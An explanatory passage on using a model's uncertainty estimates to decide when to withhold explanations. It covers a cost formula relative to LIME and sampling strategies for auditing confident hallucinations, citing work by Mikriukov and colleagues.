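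Uncertainty can separate reliable explanations from unreliable ones only if it varies between inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues check this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's uncertainty by its average. A ratio near zero means the model is about equally uncertain about every input. On the wine data, the ratio ranged from 0.50 for the random forest to 1.40 for logistic regression.

Estimating uncertainty can be much cheaper than explaining an answer. Mikriukov and colleagues give the cost of withholding some explanations, relative to explaining everything, as

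m / d + (1 − ν),

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation and ν is the share of explanations withheld. With their settings for a neural network, m is 50 and LIME's d is 5,000. If a system withholds half of its explanations, the cost is 0.01 + 0.5, or 51%, and the uncertainty estimate accounts for only one point of that.

Uncertainty estimates can't identify confident errors, however. A hallucination and a true answer that each have an estimated 5% chance of being wrong get the same expected explanation quality, 88%, although the rate for errors is 50%. Someone has to check a sample of real answers to find out how good explanations are on such errors.

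Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. It is unsure of 1,000, of which 20% are wrong, and confident about 9,000, of which 1% are wrong. Checking 1,000 answers at random would find about 29 errors. Checking 500 from each group would find about 105, and weighting each group by its true size would still give a fair overall estimate. But only about 5 of the 105 errors would come from confident answers, and those 5 would have to represent all 90 confident errors. A team mainly concerned about confident hallucinations would do better to check mostly confident answers, even though it would find fewer errors.
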